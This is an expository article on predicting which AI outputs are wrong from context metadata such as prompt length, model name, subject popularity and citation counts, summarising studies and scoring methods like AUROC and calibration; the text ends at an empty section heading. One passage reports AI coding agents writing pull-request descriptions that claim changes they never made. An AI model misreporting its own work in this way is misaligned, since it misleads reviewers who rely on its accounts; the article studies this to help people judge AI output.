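# Predicting which AI outputs to trust from context metadata rather than content

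## What context metadata is and how an error predictor is scored

An error predictor is any rule or model that gives the probability that an AI system's output is wrong. The obvious way to build one is to have a person read the output or a second model grade it. Another way is to use context metadata, which means facts about an output's circumstances that are available without reading its text, such as the length of the prompt, the date of the question, the tools that ran and the question's field.

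An AI agent is a system that works through a task in steps and can operate other software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of a customer-support agent that looks up a user's order history and usually gives accurate recommendations. Sometimes a rate limit blocks the lookup, and the agent falls back on generic advice. That advice could read well, but a log of the session would show the failed lookup, and anyone who saw the log would have reason to doubt the advice before reading it.

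Ezell and colleagues sort the contextual causes of such incidents into task definition, tools and information. Metadata is the part of this context that is recorded as a count, a label or a timestamp. The context also includes things that someone can find only by reading, such as malicious instructions on a web page.

### Three tiers

What separates the tiers is how much somebody has to read.

Context metadata includes facts that can be recorded without reading the prompt or the answer, such as dates, the model's name, the tools it called, and counts of tokens (the word fragments that language models take in and put out). Ordinary logging software can already collect most of these. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of an open standard for such logs, lists the model's name, the token counts and the reason the model stopped among the routine fields.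 Prompts and answers are opt-in, with a warning that they are likely to contain sensitive information, so a company may well have a year of metadata about its AI system without any of the text.

Query-derived labels take more work to produce because an annotator or program must read the question and assign a domain, a difficulty rating, or a measure of how popular the person or place in the question is. They still count as context metadata because assigning them doesn't require reading the answer. However, labeling introduces its own errors. For example, a classifier that labels a tax question as arithmetic gives the error predictor a wrong input.

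Context metadata excludes the answer's content (the text, code or decision that the system returns), the model's internals (its token probabilities and activations), and any confidence the model reports when asked. Internals resemble metadata in that no human reads them, but they come from the same computation as the answer. Combining them with metadata such as token counts would make it impossible to test whether the circumstances alone predict errors.

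### Hard cases

Answer length is a borderline case. It is a property of the output, but it counts as metadata under the no-reading test because a log records it as a number. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how well output length separates right answers from wrong ones in eight open-weight models, using AUROC, a measure on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Length scored between 0.757 and 0.965 on open-ended mathematics, but only between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Althoubi attributes the difference to the fact that length varies widely in open-ended mathematics and follows the difficulty of the problem. Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025), in *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, obtained 0.62 to 0.79 for models that write out their working before they answer, which falls within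 Althoubi's multiple-choice range.

The relationship between length and accuracy also varies by model. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted each model's answers to a mathematics benchmark into ten bands by length. DeepSeek-R1 got 93.3% right in its best bands and 44.4% in its longest. For QwQ-32B, which generally writes long answers, accuracy fell gradually by about 27 points, and the longest band was not the worst.

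Features that seem to measure content can also reflect length. Althoubi counted hedging words such as "maybe" and "wait" in one model's output, which requires the text, and got an AUROC of 0.807. After controlling for length, the score fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Anyone who wants to show that reading an answer helps predict errors should probably first check how well its token count alone predicts them.

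An agent's error messages fall on both sides of the line. The class of an error (a timeout, say, or the code 500 for a server fault) is a short identifier from a small set, and OpenTelemetry has a field for exactly that. Counting such codes needs no reading. The body of the message is text, and whoever interprets it is reading the record of the work. And a run without error codes isn't necessarily a clean run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,184 failed runs by coding agents at a command line. Half of the runs had already made their decisive error by step 7, but outwardly visible evidence of trouble typically came only around step 16. (The models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 among them, date from 2025, so the step numbers may have moved since.)

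The description attached to an AI agent's code change is a self-report rather than context metadata, because the agent wrote it. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 23,247 pull requests (proposed code changes, submitted for review) from five AI agents and flagged 1.7% of them for descriptions that badly mismatched the code. That figure is approximate, since about a quarter of the flags were false alarms when they compared them with hand-labelled cases. Among the fully or partly mismatched descriptions that they classified by hand, the most common fault, at 45.4%, was claiming changes that the agent had never made.

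The agent's name does count as metadata, and it was informative here. The flagged share was 8.7% for GitHub Copilot and 0.4% for Devin. The size of the change also counts, since a long description of an empty change is suspicious even before anyone reads the description.

### When a feature becomes available

A feature is no use for a decision that comes before the feature exists.

| Available | Facts that need no reading | Query-derived labels |
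|---|---|---|
| Before generation | model name, prompt length, date, tools on offer | domain, entity popularity, rated difficulty |
| During generation | turns so far, tool calls so far, error codes so far | nothing new |
| After generation | answer length, reason for stopping, total running time | nothing new |

A router, which picks the model that will answer a query, usually has only the metadata available before the model starts generating. For a mathematics problem, that can still be a fair amount. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) built a baseline from such metadata: the benchmark's difficulty level, the topic, five surface statistics of the problem text (such as its character count) and the identity of the model.

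Researchers sometimes test a predictor of agent failure "halfway through" a run. The halfway point is known only once the run has ended, so a checkpoint placed there leaks the run's final length into the prediction. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) places its checkpoints at fixed numbers of turns instead. Short runs have finished by turn 20, however, so a predictor that seems to improve between turn 5 and turn 20 may simply be scored on a different set of runs. The paper therefore also follows one fixed set of runs, all at least ten turns long, across the early checkpoints.

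### Assessors

An error predictor can be a one-line rule ("check anything with a prompt over 50,000 tokens") or a trained model. An assessor is a separate model that predicts another system's success on each item. *Training on the Test Set* (Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed, 2022) introduced assessors as probability estimators trained on a system's test results, and proposed that every deployed AI system should come with one. Later work, summarised in *100 instances is all you need* (2024), applied assessors to language models and used a small model to reject almost half of the items a larger model would have failed, before the larger model ran.

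An assessor can take almost any information about the item as input. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes inputs ranging from the raw text of the question to ratings of its cognitive demands. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, excludes the model's outputs but allows the activations that the question produces inside the model. An assessor that uses these activations relies on model internals, so not every assessor is a metadata predictor.

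### Scoring an error predictor

In an invented example, a company has 1,000 answers from an AI system and has since found out which ones were wrong. It sorts all the answers into two groups using a single piece of metadata, such as whether the question concerned a recent event.

| Group | Answers | Wrong | Right | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | 600 | 60 | 540 | 10% |
| High-risk | 400 | 140 | 260 | 35% |
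| All | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | 20% |

The base rate is the share of outputs in a group that are wrong. It is 20% for the whole set, 10% for the first part and 35% for the second.

Suppose the company accepts the low-risk answers and sends the others to human reviewers. This is selective prediction, which means accepting some outputs and withholding or escalating the rest. Coverage, the share of outputs accepted without further checking, is 60%, and one accepted answer in ten is wrong. If the reviewers catch every error in the answers they check, they find 140 of the 200 errors, or 70%, and the other 60 reach customers. If they checked 400 answers picked at random instead, they could expect to find 80 errors.

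Pacchiardi and colleagues score a system and its assessor together, by the coverage the pair can reach while keeping errors within a set tolerance. In the invented example, a company that tolerates 20% error accepts every answer, and one that tolerates 10% accepts 600. A company that needs 5% accepts none, because the feature can't be used to pick a safer subset of those 600. Their comparison of two driving systems illustrates the reason for scoring this way. One system always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other does better on average but fails at random. They consider the first system safer because a human can take over when it gets dark.

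AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong output ranks as riskier than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. The example contains 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one wrong and one right answer. In 140 × 540 = 75,600 pairs, the wrong answer is in the high-risk group and the right one is in the low-risk group, so they are ranked correctly. Another 60 × 260 = 15,600 pairs are ranked in the wrong order, and the remaining 68,800 are ties.

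AUROC = (75,600 + ½ × 68,800) / 160,000 ≈ 0.69

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. A predictor that gives every low-risk answer a 10% chance of being wrong and every high-risk answer a 35% chance is perfectly calibrated on these data. A predictor that gives 1% and 2% instead has the same AUROC, because it ranks the answers in the same order, but it would badly mislead anyone who took the 2% at face value. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, penalizes such errors, and lower scores are better. It is 0.145 for the calibrated predictor and 0.193 for the one that gives 1% and 2%. A predictor that ignores the feature and gives every answer a 20% chance scores 0.160, which is better than using the feature with badly calibrated probabilities.

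Calibration also seems to transfer less well than ranking. Althoubi fitted predictors that combined six confidence signals on one family of models and applied them to another. The ranking mostly held up, but in one transfer the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies, was 0.343, against 0.097 for a predictor fitted on the family it was tested on. Those signals included model internals, so the exact figures don't apply to metadata, but the invented example can show the same mechanism. If the errors double in both groups, to 120 and 280, AUROC rises to 0.75 even though the error rate among accepted answers rises from 10% to 20%.

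### Between groups and within a group

The 68,800 ties in the example are exactly the pairs in which both answers come from the same group. Inside either group every answer gets the same score, so AUROC there is 0.5. All the skill lies in the other 91,200 pairs, where the AUROC is 0.83. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two, and Bulut and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues both write it in this form:

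pooled AUROC = *w* × within-group AUROC + (1 − *w*) × between-group AUROC

Here *w* is the fraction of wrong–right pairs that come from the same group, which is 0.43 in the example. With hundreds of groups, *w* is close to zero, so the pooled figure measures almost only how well the predictor ranks the groups.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues illustrate this with two real programming tasks, each of which the same agent attempted ten times. It solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that assigns every run its task's observed failure rate has a pooled AUROC of 0.900, but an AUROC of 0.500 within each task. In the benchmarks they studied, more than 99.93% of the pairs compare different tasks or different models. On a collection of 80,036 runs, a reference predictor that used only each model's failure rate on each task reached 0.945. On another collection, with 17 models and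 ten domains, a predictor using two labels derived from the query (difficulty tier and domain) reached 0.826, compared with 0.568 for one using the model's name. None of these predictors can distinguish a successful run from a failed run of the same task by the same model.

Predictors that use signals from inside the model can have the same weakness. Bulut rebuilt a published method that uses these signals, after four tokens, to predict whether the model will solve a problem. The pooled AUROC was 0.849, but the AUROC within a problem was 0.496. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports a milder case for the logit gap, another internal signal, with an AUROC of 0.801 on pairs from different questions and 0.583 on pairs from the same question. If a benchmark records only one attempt per problem, *w* is zero and nobody can compute the within-problem AUROC.

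Pooling can even reverse a pattern. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) links this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in combined data disappears or flips inside the groups, and warns that pooled scores can rank two methods in the wrong order. The length of an agent's run shows a somewhat similar effect. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 runs, in which any given agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, but when different agents attempted the same task, the failed runs were often shorter.

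How outputs should be grouped depends on the decision. Domain separates medical questions from arithmetic, and a difficulty rating can separate two medical questions. Neither can separate two attempts by one model at the same question, because both attempts carry the same labels. That requires a feature that varies between attempts, such as response length, and most such features appear only during or after generation. *ShorterBetter* (2025) collected ten responses to each of 150 mathematics problems from two small models and kept the problems that had both right and wrong responses. On the same problem, wrong responses were longer than right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for one model and 5,910 for the other. However, *U-Space* (2026) found that the lengths of right and wrong answers overlap substantially, and treats length as useful in aggregate but insufficient for judging a single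 answer.

A company deciding which group of answers its reviewers should read may need only between-group prediction. Deciding whether to stop an agent in the middle of a task requires within-task prediction, because the task is already fixed. When Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget, stopping runs early helped only once the within-task AUROC reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors they tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

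## Task familiarity

Familiarity is how much material relevant to a task was in the model's training data. Like a question's domain, it is the same for every attempt at a question, so it can only distinguish one question from another. Measuring it directly requires access to the training data, which most AI companies keep private, so researchers usually use popularity instead. Popularity is a label derived from the query for how much attention a subject gets, measured by page views, citations or search hits.

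Familiarity is separate from difficulty. The year in which a minor Danish painter married is easy to read off a page but nearly impossible to recall without one. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that human annotators did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, where models did worst. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the annotators had the Wikipedia text in front of them and pages on rare subjects tend to be short. Still, the result makes it unlikely that questions about rare facts are simply harder.

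### Counting documents and page views

The idea of predicting errors from training frequency comes mainly from two papers from late 2022. Kandpal and colleagues studied models whose training data was public. They counted the training documents relevant to each question, such as those mentioning both Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM-176B, an open model, answered 25% of questions correctly when there were about ten such documents and more than 55% when there were ten thousand. To test whether the relationship was causal, they deleted the relevant documents for a sample of questions, about 30% of the training set, and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had lost many documents.

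An easier method is to count every document that mentions Dante, whether or not it mentions the other name. That count correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two names occurred together fewer than five times. This is a problem for any predictor based on popularity, because some facts about famous people are obscure.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, tried to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. They wrote about 14,000 questions covering 16 types of relation (a person's occupation, a film's director and so on) and measured the popularity of each question's subject by its monthly Wikipedia page views. The correlation between popularity and a correct answer was about 0.1 for one of the smallest models and about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. The correlation also depended on the relation.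 Models did well on questions about a subject's country at every level of popularity, apparently because a name often reveals the country.

Mallen and colleagues then built a system that fetched a Wikipedia passage only when the subject's popularity fell below a threshold. This raised accuracy by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Fetching a passage every time was worse, because a misleading passage could lead the model to give a wrong answer about a popular subject when it would otherwise have been right.

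Later tests with open training data show the same basic pattern. In *NanoKnow* (2026), accuracy was more than twice as high on questions whose answers appeared in more than 50 training documents as on those whose answers appeared in one to five. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that, for Pythia-12B, the frequency of the person or place predicted accuracy better than the frequency of the particular name in the question. A popularity lookup should therefore identify which person or place the question refers to before measuring frequency.

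### Why rare facts go missing

Language models need to see a fact many times in training to memorise it reliably. *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* (2020) varied how often facts appeared in the training data of BERT, an early language model, and found that it memorised about 80% of the facts that appeared 100 times and almost none that appeared fewer than 15 times. The amount of knowledge a model can store is also limited. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) trained small models on synthetic biographies, with 1,000 exposures to each fact, and none stored more than 2.3 bits of knowledge per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model).

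Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put frequency and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and scored whether the references were real and relevant. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the best fit was:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ *P* + 0.46 log₁₀ *S* − 5.19)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, *P* is the model's size in billions of parameters, and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula gives 0.58 for climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 for preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. The two variables explain 60% of the variance, and size alone accounts for 42 of those percentage points. A tenfold larger model makes up for a topic having roughly 1,600 times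 fewer works, so a popularity threshold tuned on one model will probably be wrong for its successor.

Smith and colleagues motivate the formula with an account of interference. A network stores more facts than it has separate directions to store them in, so the facts overlap. A frequent fact leaves a trace strong enough to stand out from the overlap, and a rare one doesn't. More parameters mean less overlap. They are careful to call this an inspiration for the formula rather than a derivation of it. (Smith also co-founded the service that graded the references, though the other four authors ran the check of its verdicts against human raters.)

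Across all 38 models, the median rank correlation between a topic's frequency and the quality of the references was 0.55, but among the newest models it was 0.02 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and −0.04 for Grok 3. DeepSeek V4 Pro still scored 0.90 on climate change and only 0.43 on rural school dropout. In these newer models, rarity probably lowers quality only for the very rarest topics, which barely affects a correlation over 24 topics.

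Large models may store most rare facts but have trouble recalling them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested storage and recall separately on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they gave the model the article's text up to the fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about it. To test recall, they asked about the fact without the article, in two phrasings and in both directions. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. But it could directly recall only 63.3% of the rare facts it had stored, compared with 84.6% of the popular ones. When the model reasoned before answering, the gap in recall between rare and popular facts shrank from about 21 points to 12.5.

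Smaller models seem to have real gaps in their knowledge. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident errors by models with seven or eight billion parameters and measured where the right answer ranked among the model's possible next words. The median rank was fifth or sixth for common facts and between 16th and 42nd for rare ones. More than a third of the right answers for rare facts weren't in the top 100.

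An error predictor can work without determining whether the model lacks a fact or has stored it but can't recall it. The predictor must account for whether the model reasoned before answering, because popularity predicts errors less well when it did.

### How well page views track exposure

OLMo is a family of language models with fully published training data, so Wikipedia page views, a stand-in for how often something appears in that data, can be checked against actual counts. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, searched OLMo's 7.4 trillion tokens for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, counting each under all its unambiguous names. They compared the counts with page views up to the end of 2024, when the training data ends. The average rank correlation was 0.755, where 1 means the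 two orderings agree completely.

That number overstates how useful page views are. For each type of entity, Mozafari and colleagues took only the 200 least-mentioned and the 200 most-mentioned out of 5,000, and a measure that can only tell the two extremes apart will score well on such a sample. The correlation was 0.408 among the most-mentioned entities alone and 0.101 among the least-mentioned (for places it was slightly negative). Part of the drop comes from the selection itself, since entities chosen for being rare can't differ much in how rare they are. AUROC is affected by the same gap between pooled and within-group figures. Page views can separate famous entities from obscure ones but are nearly useless for ranking the obscure ones, so a single cut-off is easier to defend than a finely graded risk score.

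Some proxies for familiarity measure how often a topic comes up in the wrong kind of text. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) asked models for the standard codes of clinical concepts and estimated how common each concept is from 100,000 hospital discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the rate of invented codes was −0.04. Hospitals don't put discharge summaries on the web, so models may not have often seen the code for a diagnosis that doctors write down every day.

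Reliability also depends on what the model has to do with its knowledge. *Beyond Questions* (2026) used the number of statements about an entity in Wikidata, a public database of facts, as a proxy for popularity. DeepSeek V3.2's precision, the share of its statements that were right, rose from 0.37 for the least-documented entities to 0.48 for the most-documented. GPT-5.4's fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Over the same range, GPT-5.4's coverage of the known facts rose from 34% to 47%, so it seems to have stated more about popular entities and got a larger share of it wrong. Someone who trusted GPT-5.4 more on popular entities would therefore have chosen to check the profiles that were, on average, more precise.

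### Citation counts and invented authors

Academic papers are a convenient test because each has a fixed list of authors and a public measure of its fame. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers, drawn from eight disciplines and 13 bands of citation count, and asked who wrote each one. The error score is the share of all distinct names, across the real list and the model's list, that appear on only one of them. If Ng, Ruiz and Weber wrote a paper and the model answers Ng, Ruiz and Patel, two of the four names (Weber and Patel) appear on only one list, so the score is 0.5.

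For papers with at most two citations, the score was above 0.98 for every model. For the most-cited papers, it was 0.36 for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 0.17 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The relationship held in every discipline, but was weaker in some. After controlling for number of authors, title length, year and discipline, Zhong and colleagues found that each doubling of citations cut the odds of an error by about 35%. Five doublings, such as from 4 citations to 128, would reduce the odds to about 12% of their original value.

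This is a strong rule for deciding what to trust, but it gives little help in choosing among obscure papers. In the pool of 1.92 million papers from which the sample came, 37% had at most two citations and 79% had fewer than 33, so a librarian who followed the rule would correctly distrust the model on most of the literature.

The models could recognise names that they mostly failed to produce. When GPT-4o chose the right team from four options, it scored 79% on the least-cited papers, after correction for guessing. It did worse when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, but still far better than chance. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that recall is the weak point.

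The error rates themselves don't carry over to an assistant in everyday use. The prompt didn't allow "I don't know" as an answer, and the models had no web search, which would often settle a question about authorship.

### When the subject is well known

A model may also make mistakes because a subject appeared very often in its training data. Barack Obama's name, for example, appears near Chicago in many documents. A model that relies on this association will correctly complete a sentence about a city where Obama studied, but may also give Chicago as his birthplace. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls such mistakes associated hallucinations and argues that a subject's popularity can't be used to detect them.

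They had LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, complete 12,293 factual sentences. To sort the errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the end of the sentence and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If the prediction changed more than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as association-driven. They also divided the subjects into three bins by Wikipedia page views.

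| Subject's popularity | Right | Wrong through association | Wrong without association | All wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest bin | 5% | 1% | 94% | 95% |
| Highest bin | 52% | 14% | 34% | 48% |

Popularity is a good predictor of errors without association, which fall from 94% in the lowest popularity bin to 34% in the highest. When Cheang and colleagues used page views to separate these errors from right answers, the AUROC was 0.87. For association errors it was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. This may be because, once the errors without association are excluded, association errors make up 14 of the remaining 66 percentage points (21%) in the highest bin and 1 of 6 (17%) in the lowest, so they are no less likely on popular subjects.

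How much that matters depends on what people ask about. If 900 of 1,000 questions concern subjects in the highest popularity bin and 100 concern subjects in the lowest, the model gets 432 of the first group wrong and 95 of the second. A company that sends only the questions about unpopular subjects to a reviewer catches 95 of the 527 errors, or 18%, and only one of the 127 association errors, even though nearly every answer the reviewer sees is wrong.

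The 14% shouldn't be taken as a constant of nature. The line between the two kinds of error is a threshold that Cheang and colleagues chose, and a different one would move errors across it. Nor would a large current model get 48% of such questions wrong. But the objection doesn't depend on the exact figure. It needs only some errors that become more common as a subject becomes better known, and the rise from 1% to 14% is hard to put down to the threshold. (The probability that the model gave its own answer was no better at spotting them, with an AUROC of 0.49.)

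### Competing associations

What matters for these errors is how the right association compares with its rivals. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, give the example of a model that, asked for a famous singer in North Korea, names Kim Jong Un. "North Korea" drowns out "singer". To study the effect cleanly, they trained models from scratch on artificial pairs of statements that shared most of their wording, and made one statement in each pair between 2 and 100 times as common as the other. The rate at which the common statement's answer displaced the rare one's followed a simple law:

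error rate = α log(*r* / *r*₀)

where *r* is the ratio between the two frequencies and α and *r*₀ are constants. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of points to the error rate. The training data contained no falsehoods, so bad data can't be the explanation. Larger models made more of these errors, which is the opposite of how size affects simple gaps in knowledge. Two facts that a model has met equally often can therefore carry quite different risks, if one has a dominant rival and the other has none.

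In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) found something similar at the level of single phrases. For example, they asked a model for a musician who recorded for Warner Bros. but did not play with the All-Stars. The right answer is Rod Stewart, but the model picked Eric Clapton, who did play with them. They attribute the error to the model's stronger association between the record label and Clapton, which outweighs the word "not". In a controlled test, they trained three models further on facts about invented people and varied how often each fact appeared. The more often an association appeared in training, the more the model's later answers favored it.

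In the analysed questions about scientists, pairs of phrases that pulled towards opposite answers made up 19.3% of pairs where the model was wrong and 13.7% where it was right, a modest difference. Strong associations were about equally common in right and wrong answers, so their presence alone is a poor predictor of error.

Fame alone is also a poor predictor. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) had models choose between two scientists. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, contrary to what one might expect. For GPT at its high reasoning setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the rest. A useful predictor would have to compare how strongly the subject is tied to the right answer and to the wrong one. Looking up the tie to the wrong answer requires seeing what the model answered, so the predictor would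 have to use content.

### Asking an easy question first

Someone without access to a model's training data can test its familiarity with a topic by turning off web search and asking it an easy question whose answer is quick to check. This is more direct than counting page views. If the model fails, its answers to harder questions on that topic deserve distrust. The test doesn't require reading the answer being judged, and one result can serve for every later question on the topic.

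An engineer who wanted to use language models in critical work tried this as the first of two steps. The second is to turn search back on, ask the real question several times in fresh conversations, and see whether the answers agree. The second step uses the text of the answers rather than context metadata, so the evidence for the two steps needs separating.

The trial used four models and eight sports leagues, from the NFL to Finnish women's basketball. Half of its 640 questions were hard ones about a league's total playing time in a season, and half were easy ones about the winning score in a final. The three leagues with the least web coverage had the lowest accuracy on the hard question and more wrong answers and refusals on the easy one. The evidence for the familiarity step is limited to this pattern across eight leagues.

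Averaging each set of five repeats gave 64 data points for the hard questions. Across these points, the stability of the answers accounted for 94% of the variation in accuracy. That rose to 99.5% after the engineer dropped the 12 points where the model had declined the easy question. The engineer kept the points where the model answered the easy question wrongly, so the trial tested a filter on refusals, not the rule of distrusting a model that fails the easy question. Gemini 3 Flash never declined, even when asked about seasons after its training data ended, so the filter could not apply to it.

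The close fit between accuracy and stability also follows partly from how they are defined. If four of five answers are right and the fifth is 15% too low, average accuracy is 97% and stability, as the engineer defined it, is about 93%. If the fifth is 30% too low, the figures are 94% and 86%. As long as most of the model's answers are right, the two move together whatever the model is doing. The test half of the data also used the same leagues and questions as the half that produced the rule.

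*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers better support for the first step, although it had a different purpose. In its tests, models chose between two scientists and also answered two separate probes of the facts underlying each choice. GPT-5.2 made errors on 6% of the choices when it had passed both probes and on 37% when it had not. The 13% of questions with a failed probe contained 47% of the errors. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the error rates were 3% and 27%, but it failed so few probes that they flagged only a fifth of its errors. The probes tested the exact facts needed for each choice, so an easy question about the general topic would presumably predict errors less well.

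When a model passes a probe, the remaining errors are those where it has the facts but still picks the wrong answer. Asking the same question repeatedly may not catch these errors either. *DECK* (2026) sorted errors by whether a model repeats them and how confident it is. On popular subjects, errors that the model repeated with confidence were the most common type in all three models, making up between 53% and 87% of errors. This result is based on only 45 questions, and the increase over less popular subjects was statistically clear only for Llama-3-8B. On rare subjects, errors varied more from one attempt to the next, though GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes gave the most common answer to that type of question every time, such as "politician" for an occupation.

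## Context length

Context length is the number of tokens given to a model in one call, including the instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the question. A model's context window is the largest input it accepts. The token count is known before the model answers.

Context length has to be measured for a single model call. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes a system in which subagents divide up a long input. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system scored above 76% on inputs of up to 4 million tokens, with no steady decline as inputs grew longer. But each subagent worked on only part of the input, so the result doesn't show how Sonnet 4.5 performs on one long prompt.

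### What changes along with length

A prompt of 100,000 tokens usually differs from one of 1,000 in more than length. The passage the model needs is more likely to be in the middle. The prompt usually contains more distractors, which are passages that compete with the relevant ones but don't help with the answer. The conversation may also have had more turns, and people tend to supply long inputs for harder tasks. Any of these factors can cause errors, and the token count alone doesn't identify which one did.

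*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) placed a maths problem either in the middle of other text or at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy at the end brought all nine models within four points of their accuracy with the problem only at the end, so position caused most of the accuracy loss at that length. At 64,000 tokens, two of four models were still 10 and 12 points short even with the second copy. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found no detectable effect of where a rule stood in a coding agent's configuration file, although the study may have been too small to find one.

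Spreading requests over more turns can improve or worsen the output, depending on the model. In *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), models built a website from ten requests, given either in one message or over ten turns. Claude 4 Sonnet passed 77.5% of the checks when the requests came together and 45.5% when they came one at a time, partly because it overwrote working features. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with one request at a time, passing 75.0% of the checks compared with 57.2% when the requests came together.

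Difficulty is probably the most misleading of the four. *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) asked models to trace chains of citations between scientific papers, varying the length of the chain while keeping prompts at about 200,000 tokens. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 75% on chains of 8 papers to 54% on chains of 32. In the coding tasks of *ProgramDistill* (2026), scores fell as the number of dependent repairs grew, even among runs with similar prompt sizes. Within a single task, runs with longer prompts did slightly better, if anything (correlation 0.11). A token count that predicts failure across tasks may therefore not help choose between two runs of the same task.

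### Isolating length

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tried to vary only the context length. They split short problems, with the evidence at the start and the question at the end, and put padding in between. The tasks were adding three numbers from a list of 50, school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and writing short programs (HumanEval).

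In a separate retrieval test, the model had to recite the evidence and the question exactly. With 30,000 tokens of essays as padding, Llama-3.1-8B could recite 97% of the MMLU problems, the same share as with no padding, but its accuracy in answering them fell from 63.2% to 39.0%.

The essays might still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with whitespace. They then masked the padding so the model could not attend to it, leaving only the distance between the evidence and the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in points, with 30,000 tokens of each kind of padding.

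| Model and task | Accuracy without padding | Essays | Whitespace | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, adding numbers | 96.0% | −85.0 | −48.0 | −50.0 |
| Llama, GSM8K | 87.8% | −12.3 | −7.0 | −19.6 |
| Llama, MMLU | 63.2% | −24.2 | −20.2 | −21.1 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 57.3% | −47.6 | −31.7 | −50.0 |
| Mistral, adding numbers | 68.0% | −66.0 | −28.0 | −34.0 |
| Mistral, GSM8K | 70.6% | −34.2 | −30.0 | −15.1 |
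| Mistral, MMLU | 54.1% | −20.3 | −14.0 | −11.8 |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 34.8% | −34.8 | −11.0 | −7.9 |

(The accuracies are from the essay runs. The other runs started from slightly different figures, at most about six points lower.)

Essays lowered scores more than whitespace did in every row, so distraction matters. But scores still fell by at least 7.9 points when the padding was masked. Some of that drop comes from distance. When Du and colleagues put the whitespace before the evidence, so that the evidence was next to the question, Llama's score on the addition task fell by 20 points instead of 48.

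The term "perfect retrieval" is slightly too strong. With 30,000 tokens of essays, exact recitation fell by 17 points for Llama on the addition task and by 28.9 points for Mistral on MMLU. A model that can recite a fact on request may also fail to use it when solving the problem. In one example with 25,000 spaces of padding, the model worked out that a variable equalled 100 but then gave up as if the value were missing.

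The closed models' scores mostly fell much less, though Du and colleagues tested these models only with whitespace. At 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o lost at most 7 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 lost at most 3.9 and gained 6.2 on GSM8K. A Claude model was the exception, falling from 82.2% to 14.6% on MMLU. That is well below the 25% it would get by guessing among four options, so it may have stopped giving answers in the expected form.

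### Answering from documents

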